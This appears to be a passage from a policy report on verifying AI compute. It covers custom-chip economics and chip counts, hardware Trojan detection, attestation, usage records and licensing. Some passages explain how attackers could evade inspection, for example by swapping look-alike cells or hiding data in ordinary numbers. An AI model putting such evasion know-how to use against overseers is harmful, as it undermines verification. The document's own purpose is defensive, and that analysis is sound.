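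The denominator is the company's saving on each ASIC, before design costs. If it is zero or negative, no volume is large enough to recover those costs.

For example, if F = $500 million, g = $30,000, a = $10,000 and r = 0.8, each ASIC does $24,000 worth of GPU work and costs $10,000, so it saves $14,000. At that rate, the company recovers the $500 million after about 35,700 chips. A company that needs 100,000 ASICs would spend $1.5 billion, including F, compared with $2.4 billion for 80,000 GPUs that do the same work. One that needs only 20,000 ASICs would spend $700 million, compared with $480 million for equivalent GPUs.

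This calculation assumes that the ASIC stays useful for as long as the GPU. If it doesn't, the company has to scale r down. An ASIC that lasts two years does half as much work over its life as one that lasts four, so r falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The table shows how this and other changes affect the illustrative result.

| Case | Saving per ASIC | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $14,000 | 35,700 |
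| One-off cost doubles to $1 billion | $14,000 | 71,400 |
| ASIC lasts 3 years, GPU lasts 4 | $8,000 | 62,500 |
| ASIC lasts 2 years, GPU lasts 4 | $2,000 | 250,000 |
| GPU price falls to $20,000 | $6,000 | 83,300 |

The break-even volume doubles if the one-off cost doubles, but rises sevenfold if the ASIC's life is halved. If the ASIC lasted less than about 20 months and the GPU four years, the ASIC would never pay for itself. Model designs have changed quickly enough to make this a serious risk. A GPU might also fetch a better resale price, which would make the ASIC even harder to justify.

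A short life also means that a company may stop ordering a chip before it has bought enough to break even. If it needs 20,000 a year, it takes about 21 months to reach the break-even point of 35,700. If a new type of model makes the design obsolete after 12 months, the company will have spent $220 million more than it would have on GPUs.

The formula also leaves out electricity, though a company can add each chip's lifetime power bill to a and g. A bigger difficulty is that the company has to spend F before it knows N. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory.

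For a large cloud company the decision is much easier. Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's arithmetic speed on paper, so at an H100 price of $25,000, each Trainium2 replaces about $16,500 worth of H100s. Each one costs $4,000 to make, which leaves a saving of $12,500 per chip, and 40,000 chips would cover a one-off cost of $500 million. Amazon has installed about 35 times that many. The estimate is rough, since speed on paper is a poor guide to performance on real work, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

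### FPGAs and structured ASICs

The owner of an FPGA pays no mask costs, because the manufacturer has already designed and made the chip. The only one-off cost is the engineering work to write the configuration. But the adjustable wiring makes each FPGA expensive for the work it does.

A structured ASIC falls between an FPGA and a full ASIC. The manufacturer designs most of the chip's layers in advance and uses them for every customer. Each customer specifies a few of the upper layers, which connect the ready-made blocks into a particular circuit. Depending on the product, the customer specifies anywhere from a single layer of connections to up to six layers of wiring and six of the vertical links between them. The customer pays for a few masks instead of a full set, but gets a less efficient chip than a full ASIC and cannot change it afterwards.

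Suppose, using invented numbers, that an FPGA for a given job costs $5,000 per chip with nothing upfront, a structured ASIC costs $500 per chip plus $3 million upfront, and a full ASIC costs $50 per chip plus $30 million upfront. The FPGA is cheapest up to about 670 chips, the structured ASIC from there to 60,000, and the full ASIC after that.

Taalas makes hardwired chips in much the same way as structured ASICs, changing only two of about 100 layers for a new model. falkai's blog post *AI baked into silicon* reports that 24 engineers built the HC1 for $30 million. This second-hand figure may not include every cost, but it is plausible for a small team using an older manufacturing process. If each HC1 saved its owner $14,000, as in the earlier example, the savings would equal Taalas's spending after about 2,100 chips, though nobody has independently established the real saving.

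The next model should cost less still, because Taalas can reuse the rest of the design. This could make custom hardware affordable for much smaller organisations, which would give a verifier more owners to track. But each model needs enough buyers before it goes out of date. falkai puts the gap between new frontier models at about six months, and Taalas's two-month production time would use a third of that.

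### Thompson and Spanuth's model

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that specialised chips were spreading after decades of CPU dominance because CPUs were improving more slowly. When CPUs got much faster every year, a specialised chip soon lost its lead over them, often before it had paid for its design. The lead lasted longer once CPU progress slowed.

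In their model, a buyer chooses between one specialised chip and a series of CPUs, each newer and faster than the last. The buyer keeps the specialised chip for T years, where T is how long the same money would keep them supplied with CPUs. The specialised chip pays if its speed-up s is at least

s = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T · ln(1 + λ))

where λ is the yearly improvement in CPUs. The right-hand side is the average speed of the CPUs over those T years, with today's CPU counting as 1.

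To find T, Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip cost κ = $50 to manufacture. A CPU carries another $50 in design and other fixed costs, while each specialised chip carries its share of a one-off cost F of $30 million. Buyers replace a CPU every m = 4 years. This gives

T = (m/2) · (1 + F/(κ·N))

If 167,000 chips are made, for example, each chip's share of the one-off cost is about $180, and its total cost is $230. The same money buys CPUs for 9.2 years. If CPUs improve by 48% a year, their average speed over that period is about ten times today's, so the specialised chip must be about ten times as fast as today's CPUs to break even.

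The improvement rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which found 48% a year for 2000 to 2004 and 8% for 2008 to 2013. The model gives these minimum volumes:

| Speed-up over a CPU | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

The direction of the result is convincing, but some of the thresholds depend on data centres keeping the same chips for an implausibly long time. T is nearly 17 years at 81,000 chips and 46 years at 27,000.

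A data centre can also run several CPUs side by side, which the model leaves out. Ten CPUs at $100 each cost $1,000, so the simpler break-even formula gives $30 million divided by $950, or about 31,600 chips, for a tenfold speed-up. This is close to Thompson and Spanuth's 27,000. For a twofold speed-up it gives 200,000, well above their 81,000, so their threshold looks too low for chips with a modest advantage.

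Thompson and Spanuth also consider the cost of rewriting software. At $11 per line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to F. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would add roughly $500 million, if it could run on a specialised chip at all. This cost discourages switching in either direction, so a company that has moved its software to a specialised chip is likely to stay there.

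Google's first TPU illustrates what makes a custom chip worth the investment. In 2013 Google predicted that it would need to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Experts estimated the TPU's one-off cost at tens of millions of dollars, which was small compared with the cost of doubling that capacity.

When Thompson and Spanuth wrote, the GPU was the most common specialised chip. Today it is the general-purpose option that custom AI chips compete with, so the relevant λ is the GPU's rate of improvement. Patel and Singh note that the major vendors now release new accelerators roughly every year. By Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, fast progress in GPUs should make custom chips harder to justify. Companies keep building them anyway, probably largely because of Nvidia's prices and the enormous number of chips they need.

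### How many custom chips there are

Nvidia has disclosed more about its volumes than most of its rivals. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so Epoch treats the Blackwell figure as 3 million GPUs.

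Google publishes no figure for TPUs, but Epoch estimates that it spent roughly $12 billion on them in 2025. That would buy 2.9 million of the cheaper sixth-generation chips at about $4,100 each, or 1 million Ironwoods. Google bought a mixture, including an older training chip at about $6,000, so 2 million chips in total is a reasonable guess.

| Chip | Approximate volume | Where the figure comes from |
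|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4 million by October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 3 million by October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia, adjusted by Epoch |
| Google TPU | Perhaps 2 million in 2025 | Calculated from Epoch's spending and price estimates |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Over 1.4 million by February 2026 | Amazon |
| Meta MTIA | "Hundreds of thousands" by March 2026 | Meta |
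| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 800,000 in 2025 | Epoch, from analysts' estimates |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 110,000 in 2025 | Epoch, from the company's annual report |

Google, Amazon and Meta designed their chips mainly for their own data centres. Huawei and Cambricon, both Chinese, sell theirs to other companies.

These counts are a poor measure of computing power. It takes about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to match the rated performance of one H100, while one Ironwood matches about 2.3 H100s. Most of Meta's chips are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

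Revenue also overstates GPUs' share of computing power, because buyers pay much more for a GPU than for a custom chip that does similar work. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of all accelerator revenue. But when Epoch compared the four largest owners (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), Google had the most computing power at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

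### Counting chips that nobody sells

In the illustrative example, a company has to spend about $857 million on the design and the chips to break even. Few organisations can afford that, so a regulator that wants to count custom chips has only a few owners to ask. It can also ask their suppliers. Broadcom works on chips for both Google and Meta, and Epoch lists Marvell and Alchip as design partners for Trainium. Smaller companies can still use custom chips by renting them from a cloud provider, so the chips may have far more users than owners.

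Without cooperation from these companies, counting in-house chips is much harder than counting GPUs. An outsider can estimate Nvidia's shipments from its published revenue and the prices its customers pay. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.5 million Blackwells, which is within about 15% of Nvidia's own figures. Amazon doesn't sell Trainium chips, so Epoch had to rely on satellite images of data centres, company statements and analysts' estimates. Its initial estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia numbers and the least in its Trainium ones.

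On paper, the difference of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips equals about 730,000 H100s. An estimate that was too low by that much, rather than too high, could miss more than 35 clusters of 20,000 chips, the size Sastry and colleagues use as an example to show how visible AI computing is.

Chips that companies do sell can also be hard to count. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

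In-house chips are also harder for a verifier to obtain independently. Anyone can buy an H100 from a reseller and examine it without telling Nvidia why, and Nvidia can't choose which one they get. A verifier who wants to open up a TPU normally has to ask Google for one, and Google could hand over a specially prepared chip.

This may be starting to change. Epoch AI (2026) reported in April that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers, including the AI company Anthropic. Those sales would leave invoices that a regulator could compare with Google's declarations. They would be less useful to a verifier who needs a sample chip, because a few bulk deals with AI companies don't create a market where anyone can buy a single chip.

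## Checking that a chip matches its design

Many ways of monitoring a chip rely on what the chip reports about itself. For example, recent accelerators can use a secret key stored inside the chip to sign a statement about the software they have loaded. But the signature only proves that the statement came from something with access to the key. If someone has added a hidden circuit that leaks the key or misreports the software, false statements can carry a valid signature, and the verifier will accept them. Sensors outside the chip are less exposed to this problem, but they contain chips that also need to be checked.

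A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, and it can be very small. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes two designed for Ibex, a small processor core. A processor checks that a program has permission before letting it do something sensitive, such as reading protected memory. Replacing three tiny circuits in one version of the core, and two in another, made this check always succeed. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on start-up software. The researchers did not manufacture the altered cores, but a software update could not remove the change from a manufactured chip.

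### From source code to finished chip

A chip goes through several stages before it reaches a data centre:

1. Designers write source code that describes what the circuit should do.
2. Software translates the code into a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit from the manufacturer's library, such as one that turns a 1 into a 0.
3. More software arranges the cells and draws the wires. This produces the layout, a file that gives the exact shape of every layer.
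4. The manufacturer makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the layers onto wafers.
5. A packaging company mounts each finished die, and couriers deliver the chips.

A dishonest designer or corrupted design software could add a Trojan in the first three stages. The layout would then contain the Trojan, and the finished chip would match the layout. Comparing a chip with its layout therefore reveals only changes made after those stages.

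Attackers have many opportunities to alter a chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that an attacker could intercept the layout on its way to the factory or break into the factory's file storage. A single employee could also swap a few cells, and the production line would make the altered chip as normal. DSHR's Blog, in *Bunnie Huang's Betrusted Project* (2020), quotes Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who has edited masks himself, as saying that chips are "surprisingly malleable" even after the design is final. OSH Park's *Bunnie at 36C3* (2020), a summary of one of his talks, adds that an attacker could hide an extra component inside the package. Someone could also replace the whole chip during delivery.

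A regulator that trusts the designer but not the factory only needs to check the later stages. A rival state probably trusts neither, so it would also need to review the source code and produce its own layout from it. Chip designers are unlikely to allow this. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC depend on trade secrets to stay ahead, and that their governments would see any disclosure as a security risk.

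### Comparing a chip with its layout

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment in which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested how well electron microscopes can find Trojans. Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate, and manufacturers had made them on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. This created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design, and his colleagues searched for it without knowing what he had changed or where.

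The check works like this:

1. Technicians use chemicals and mechanical polishing to remove material until the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, are visible.
2. An electron microscope takes several thousand images of these layers.
3. Software lines the images up with the layout. Small distortions make this difficult, and on the 28-nanometre chip a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.
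4. The software compares each cell in the images with the cell that should be there according to the layout. One of the main clues is the pattern of vias, the vertical links between layers, which show up as bright dots.
5. A person examines the cells that the software flags.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change on the three older processes. It missed three on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Puschner called this cause for "cautious optimism", and his colleague Steffen Becker expected a cleaner room and a more suitable microscope to improve the results.

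Dorschel and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reanalysed the images and found that better equipment would solve only part of the problem. They combined up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, and then compared the via patterns of cells that do different things:

similarity = matching vias / (matching vias + unmatched vias)

Two cells with 12 matching vias and 4 unmatched ones score 12/16, or 0.75. On the 28-nanometre process, five pairs of cells had identical via patterns and so scored 1. Most of these pairs consisted of an inverter, which reverses a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. An attacker can therefore swap one for the other without changing the dots in the image.

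The table compares the two methods on the 24 changes in the 2023 experiment that swapped one standard cell for another, six on each process.

| Process | Swaps missed, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Swaps missed, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method | Pairs with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 | 0 | Over 5,000 | 0 |
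| 40 nm | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 | 5 |

The newer method found every swap, but Puschner's team had not chosen its replacement cells to look like the originals. When Dorschel and colleagues tested their method on the identical 28-nanometre pairs, it usually failed. The success rate of 37 out of 40 is therefore weak evidence that the checks would catch an attacker who picks the cells carefully.

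Designers can prevent this attack by telling the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for the Ibex core, it became only 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Designers have to make this change before manufacture, so it doesn't help with chips already in use.

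Neither experiment covered anything smaller than 28 nanometres, whereas Amazon's Trainium3 uses a 3-nanometre process. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as they shrink. That seems plausible, but they had data from only one 28-nanometre library. The 2023 method also raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, people would have to check about 330,000 false alarms on a chip with a billion cells.

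Even a perfect comparison of cells would miss some Trojans. The images cover only the lowest layers, so they don't show changes to the wiring above. An attacker who controls the factory could also alter the silicon's chemical treatment, changing how a transistor behaves but not its shape. Some microscope techniques can detect this, though Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip.

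### What a sample shows about a batch

The check destroys the chip, so a data centre never runs the chips that the verifier has examined. Huang's *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (Bunnie Studios) contrasts this with software. A computer can check a program immediately before running it, which leaves an attacker little time to interfere, but many people handle hardware between inspection and use. X-rays can produce detailed images without destroying the chip, but only with a particle accelerator as the source. Infrared imaging is also less damaging, but it shows less detail.

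The verifier therefore has to destroy a few chips and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a fraction p of a large batch contains a Trojan, and the verifier examines n chips at random. If the inspection always recognises an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are altered, 59 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% are altered, the verifier needs 299 samples for the same chance. At $30,000 per GPU, destroying that many chips costs about $9 million, not including the microscope work. If a delivery of 10,000 contains a single altered chip, 299 samples have a 3% chance of including it.

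Whether inspecting a sample is enough depends on where the change entered. An altered mask puts the same Trojan into every chip printed with it, so one sample might be enough, whereas a substitution during delivery could affect a single chip. According to Harack and colleagues, random inspection can work well if the cheater has to modify many chips, but not if one modified chip can get inside a protected cluster and leak data from the others. They know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so an unmodified sample can't rule out a modified chip elsewhere.

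The formula also holds only if the inspection can recognise the Trojan. If the attacker has swapped two cells that look the same, the verifier will miss the change in all 299 chips. Sampling more chips raises the chance of including an altered one, but it doesn't help the verifier recognise the alteration.

The verifier should also pick the samples, preferably from racks already in operation. This is especially important for in-house chips such as TPUs, which a verifier can't easily buy anonymously.

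### Fixed and programmable chips

GPUs, TPUs and hardwired chips all have permanent circuits, so a verifier could in principle examine each design once and then check a sample of the chips made from it. On a GPU or TPU, the verifier would still have to check the software every time it changes.

On a hardwired chip such as Taalas's HC1, the same inspection could in principle also confirm the model's weights. Inspectors would then only need to check the adapter and instructions, which is much less work than checking all the software on a GPU.

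The method from the 2023 experiment would probably not be enough to read those weights, though, because they depend on two of the chip's metal layers, while Puschner's team photographed the layers at the bottom. Dorschel and colleagues say that even the lowest metal layer is harder to prepare and analyse, because the software has to trace complicated shapes instead of locating dots. The verifier would also need to know how Taalas converts weights into metal patterns.

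A cheaper test would be to send the chip many prompts and compare its answers with those of the same model on a trusted computer. This would expose a chip that contains the wrong model, but probably not a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a rare signal. Dorschel and colleagues see this weakness in functional testing generally. Electrical tests have the same limitation, so the researchers recommend both kinds of test as routine additions to physical inspection.

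### Huang's argument for FPGAs

Huang addresses this problem by having the circuit configured after the chip leaves the factory. His handheld computer, Precursor, uses an FPGA as its main processor. According to Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, the user configures this FPGA, whereas few buyers of an ordinary processor can check what is in it.

Someone who wants to sabotage an ordinary processor at the factory can see where every part of it will be. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of unassigned logic blocks, so the attacker doesn't know which of them will later hold, say, a secret key. *Bunnie Studios*, a transcript on diyhpl.us of one of Huang's talks, adds that users can compile their own processor with a random seed, a number that affects how the software arranges the circuit. Two people can therefore start from the same source code and end up with different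 arrangements. An implant at a fixed position would then do different things on each device, or nothing useful.

This is a good argument against implants that target one particular circuit, but some parts of an FPGA are fixed at manufacture, including the circuit that loads the configuration. A Trojan there could copy or alter any design the user loads, whatever the seed. A corrupted compiler could also recognise a processor design and add a backdoor every time it compiles one. Several parties could reduce that risk by independently compiling the same design with the same seed and comparing the results, but they would still have to trust the FPGA itself.

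Huang also assumes that the user is the person who needs protection. In monitoring, the user may be the operator, who could load a compliant circuit for the inspection and a non-compliant one afterwards. The verifier would need to control the configuration, or at least detect any change to it. FPGAs are also too slow for most large-scale AI work, so his approach seems more useful for the devices that monitor accelerators than for the accelerators themselves.

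### Simple chips that rivals could trust

Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully verify an advanced accelerator after it has been made. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known technique can image all of them without destroying the chip. They suggest that rival states could instead trust a much simpler chip to monitor the accelerator from outside.

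Such a chip could sit in the network equipment between groups of accelerators. It would send the verifier cryptographic commitments to all the data that passes between them. These are short codes that don't reveal the data but make it possible to recognise later. The operator would keep the data. If the verifier later asked to examine some of it under agreed safeguards, the operator could not substitute other data, because it would not match the codes. A Trojan in the accelerator could not change codes that had already been sent.

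A monitoring chip doesn't need to do a neural network's matrix arithmetic, so it doesn't need the newest manufacturing process. Rival states could build it together in an older factory, or use a design with features large enough to inspect reliably. Harack and colleagues think some such devices might take only several months to design, build and install, whereas new security features inside accelerators would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips.

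This kind of cooperation has a precedent in the Cold War, when American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on equipment that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet facility, and work on it had begun years earlier. But a missile is far larger than a chip, and inspectors don't have to worry that it contains a secret computer program.

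Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could supply its own device if the two can't agree on one. Both devices would calculate commitments for the same traffic, and a mismatch would show that one was faulty or rigged. A third country could provide another device to help settle disputes.

A chip made on an older process might be too slow to monitor all the traffic between thousands of accelerators. Harack and colleagues therefore propose monitoring only the traffic that enters or leaves each group of accelerators, so the work inside the group would go unobserved. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the accelerators had no other way to communicate, and hidden transmitters keep getting smaller. An operator could still hide information in the last digits of ordinary numbers sent over the monitored connection.

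*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another proposal, a trusted "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure and monitor all the accelerator's instructions and data transfers. The engineers who proposed it recommend basing it on open-source security designs such as OpenTitan, which anyone can review. Ansari considers one enclosed processor easier to protect than thousands of small security circuits spread across the accelerator, but warns that the whole system would fail if someone compromised that processor. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the accelerator down.

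Ansari argues that these devices should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach to nuclear inspections. A determined state can break a seal, but inspectors will probably notice. This seems a more realistic standard for AI hardware too, if inspectors can return often enough to find a broken seal before the forbidden work is finished.

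## Proving what software a chip has loaded

Even if a verifier trusts a chip's circuits, it still needs to know what software runs on them. On most accelerators the operator can replace the software in minutes, so last month's inspection is weak evidence of what the chip is running today. Attestation gets evidence from the chip itself, as a signed statement that identifies the chip and lists the software it has loaded.

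### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a root of trust, a small protected part of the chip that holds a secret key and contains the first code to run at start-up. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the secret key can create one.
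2. When the chip starts, the root of trust calculates a hash of the next piece of software before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. Each piece of software then hashes the one after it.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number and sends them back.
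5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

Without the random number, an operator could record a good reply, load different software and send the old reply again.

Engineers call the second step measured boot. One common version combines the hashes into a running value:

m(k) = H(m(k−1), H(s(k)))

Here H is the hash function, s(k) is the software for stage k, and m(k) is the running value after that stage. Suppose an operator replaces the third stage with a program that hides itself. The second stage hashes that program before starting it, so m(3) already differs from the approved value when the program runs. To restore that value, the program would have to find an input that produces a particular hash, which no known computer could do in a reasonable time.

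Many chips also have secure boot, which restricts what the operator can load by blocking any start-up software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Measured boot instead produces evidence for someone other than the operator.

### Nvidia's confidential computing

Since the Volta generation, Nvidia's GPUs have checked that their firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) is genuine. According to Nvidia, the Hopper generation added measured boot and an on-chip root of trust. Nvidia has published only an outline of the system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the details from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

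Nvidia burns a unique secret into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs attestation reports, so different firmware would produce a different key. A chain of five certificates connects this key to an Nvidia root certificate. The verifier's software uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, which supplies the others. It also checks with an Nvidia server that none of the certificates has been revoked.

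The GPU then sends a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier downloads the approved values from another Nvidia server. If any record doesn't match its approved value, the verifier determines that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but the program that trains or runs a model starts on the attached CPU. Nvidia's system therefore needs an Intel or AMD CPU that can create a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the computer's owner can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier combines the GPU's report with one from the CPU about the software in the virtual machine. The verifier has to trust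 both Nvidia and the CPU's manufacturer.

For a single GPU, attestation works the same way on the newer Blackwell generation as on Hopper, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. The generations differ when several GPUs work together. On Hopper, Nvidia offers a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one customer. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but the traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell can encrypt that traffic and divide the server among several customers.

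Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Two customers could each use their own pair of GPUs at the same time, and the GPUs in a pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. But the operator's own software configures the switches, and attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up. A regulator would therefore have to rely partly on trust to know which chips had worked together. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack of its next generation, Vera Rubin. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than a rack holds, so a verifier would need to combine many reports and find other evidence of how the machines were connected.

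Confidential computing also reduces performance. Yin and Wang found that, with it turned on, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but data moved between CPU and GPU at about a fifth of the usual rate. As a result, language models produced 13 to 27% less output, and an operator would need 15 to 37% more chips to make up for that. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that developers would consider even a 5% increase in costs a significant burden if it came from regulation. Much of the loss seems avoidable, since changing one software setting recovered 57% of it in one of Yin and Wang's main tests. However, most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

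Security is a bigger problem for a regulator. Nvidia's system is not designed to withstand someone opening the chip package and probing the circuits. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the CPU protections it relies on, and manufacturers have had to issue updates. Outsiders also can't fully assess the GPU. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4 million locations through which a computer can read an H100's internal settings, 1,042 still returned non-zero values in confidential mode. Public documentation does not explain what all of these locations do.

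These limits are probably acceptable to a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company, because the company has little reason to dismantle its own chips to read patient records. A state that wants to hide a weapons programme does have a reason to dismantle its own chips, and it has the laboratories to do so.

### In-house chips, FPGAs and hardwired chips

When a cloud company rents out Nvidia GPUs, it can't forge an attestation report because Nvidia controls the certificates. But if a company such as Google or Amazon controlled the keys for its in-house chips, it could certify a fake chip or approve firmware that produces false reports. Attestation would still protect customers from intruders and rogue employees who don't have access to the keys, but a regulator investigating the company would have to rely almost entirely on the company's honesty.

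An independent body could hold the keys instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes regional attestation authorities under organisations such as the African Union and ASEAN, mainly so that richer countries don't control all the checks. This could help with in-house chips, but only if the authority supervised how the keys were installed, since the company could otherwise keep copies. Selling TPUs to outside customers would also help, because the company operating the chips would then be different from the one controlling the keys.

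On an FPGA, the configuration file determines the circuit, so the chip has to hash every configuration file the operator loads, as well as any ordinary software. The circuit that calculates the hash must be in the permanent part of the chip, or the operator could replace it.

This makes attestation awkward to combine with Huang's use of random seeds to defend against factory implants, because each seed produces a file with a different hash. A verifier would need to compile the design with every seed in use and approve each result separately, which would be tedious but manageable for a few hundred monitoring devices.

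On a hardwired chip such as Taalas's HC1, a certificate that identifies the exact version of the chip also identifies the base model. The operator can't change the weights, so the verifier doesn't need a hash of them, but it does need hashes of any firmware and adapters. The operator may switch adapters while the chip is running, so measuring them only at start-up isn't enough.

Prompts are harder still because they arrive constantly, often contain private information, and nobody could list all the acceptable ones for a general chatbot. A verifier could approve the operator's standing instructions, but users could still ask the model for almost anything.

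All this assumes that the chip has a signing key. Without one, correct answers only show that some computer is running the right model, though the HC1's unusual speed would be some evidence that the answers came from it.

### From software to work

Attestation shows what software a chip has loaded, but not what work the chip has done, since the same approved software can train a model or run one. The measurement is taken when the software loads, so it won't reveal whether someone later exploited a bug in that software. A report from one chip also provides no evidence about another chip that never sent one.

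Better measurements can narrow this gap but not close it. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out that attestation can only cover quantities a device can meter, such as operations, tokens or running time. People have to judge separately, outside the attestation process, whether the work caused harm. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model searching for weaknesses in a computer system. The calculation is the same whether the user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

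### Signed usage records

Continuing to sign code and data after start-up can reveal more about the work. Petrie and Aarne describe a system from EQTY Lab in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at launch. A temporary key then signs any code or data that the developer loads later for training. The developer gives the logs, software and data to an auditor, who checks them against the signatures.

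This gives the auditor a detailed account of a training run but also exposes the developer's secrets. A less intrusive option is to run an approved checking program inside the protected environment. The program examines the records and signs only its conclusion, for example that training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If the run used many chips, the program can add up their separate counts without revealing any of them.

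The records could also help to show that something did not happen, if they account for most of what the chips could have done. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 90 days they could do about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the signed records account for 40% of that, the chips could still have done about 4.7 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the operator could have trained several such models without declaring them.

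Chips often wait for memory or for each other, so 40% would not be suspicious in itself. The verifier would need a trustworthy counter showing that the chips were idle the rest of the time. The H100 already counts operations and memory use, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a determined cheat because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Signed records also cover only the chips that produce them. Petrie and Aarne note that confidential computing makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from running other software without keeping records.

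### Licences that expire

A chip could instead stop working unless someone regularly renews its licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing. The chip checks each licence itself, so it doesn't need a constant connection to the issuer.

Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie in which the chip generates a random number and the authority signs a licence containing that number and a usage allowance. Security circuits on the chip check the signature against a public key stored permanently in the silicon. They then reduce the allowance as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, they block parts the chip needs to function. Because every licence contains a new random number, the operator can't reuse an old licence.

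Petrie would spread thousands of these circuits across the chip so that disabling a few would not be enough. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this estimate is too low, because circuits that resist tampering need extra protection.

In a version from RAND, an unlicensed GPU would slow to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. Intel already sells a product based on the same basic idea, which unlocks processor features by licence.

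A licence can limit how much work a chip does or expire on a set date. A work limit requires a counter that the operator can't reset, and an expiry date requires a clock that the operator can't turn back. In both cases, the authority learns that the chip has used its allowance, but not what the chip was used for. To get that information, the authority could refuse to renew the licence until the operator hands over satisfactory usage records.

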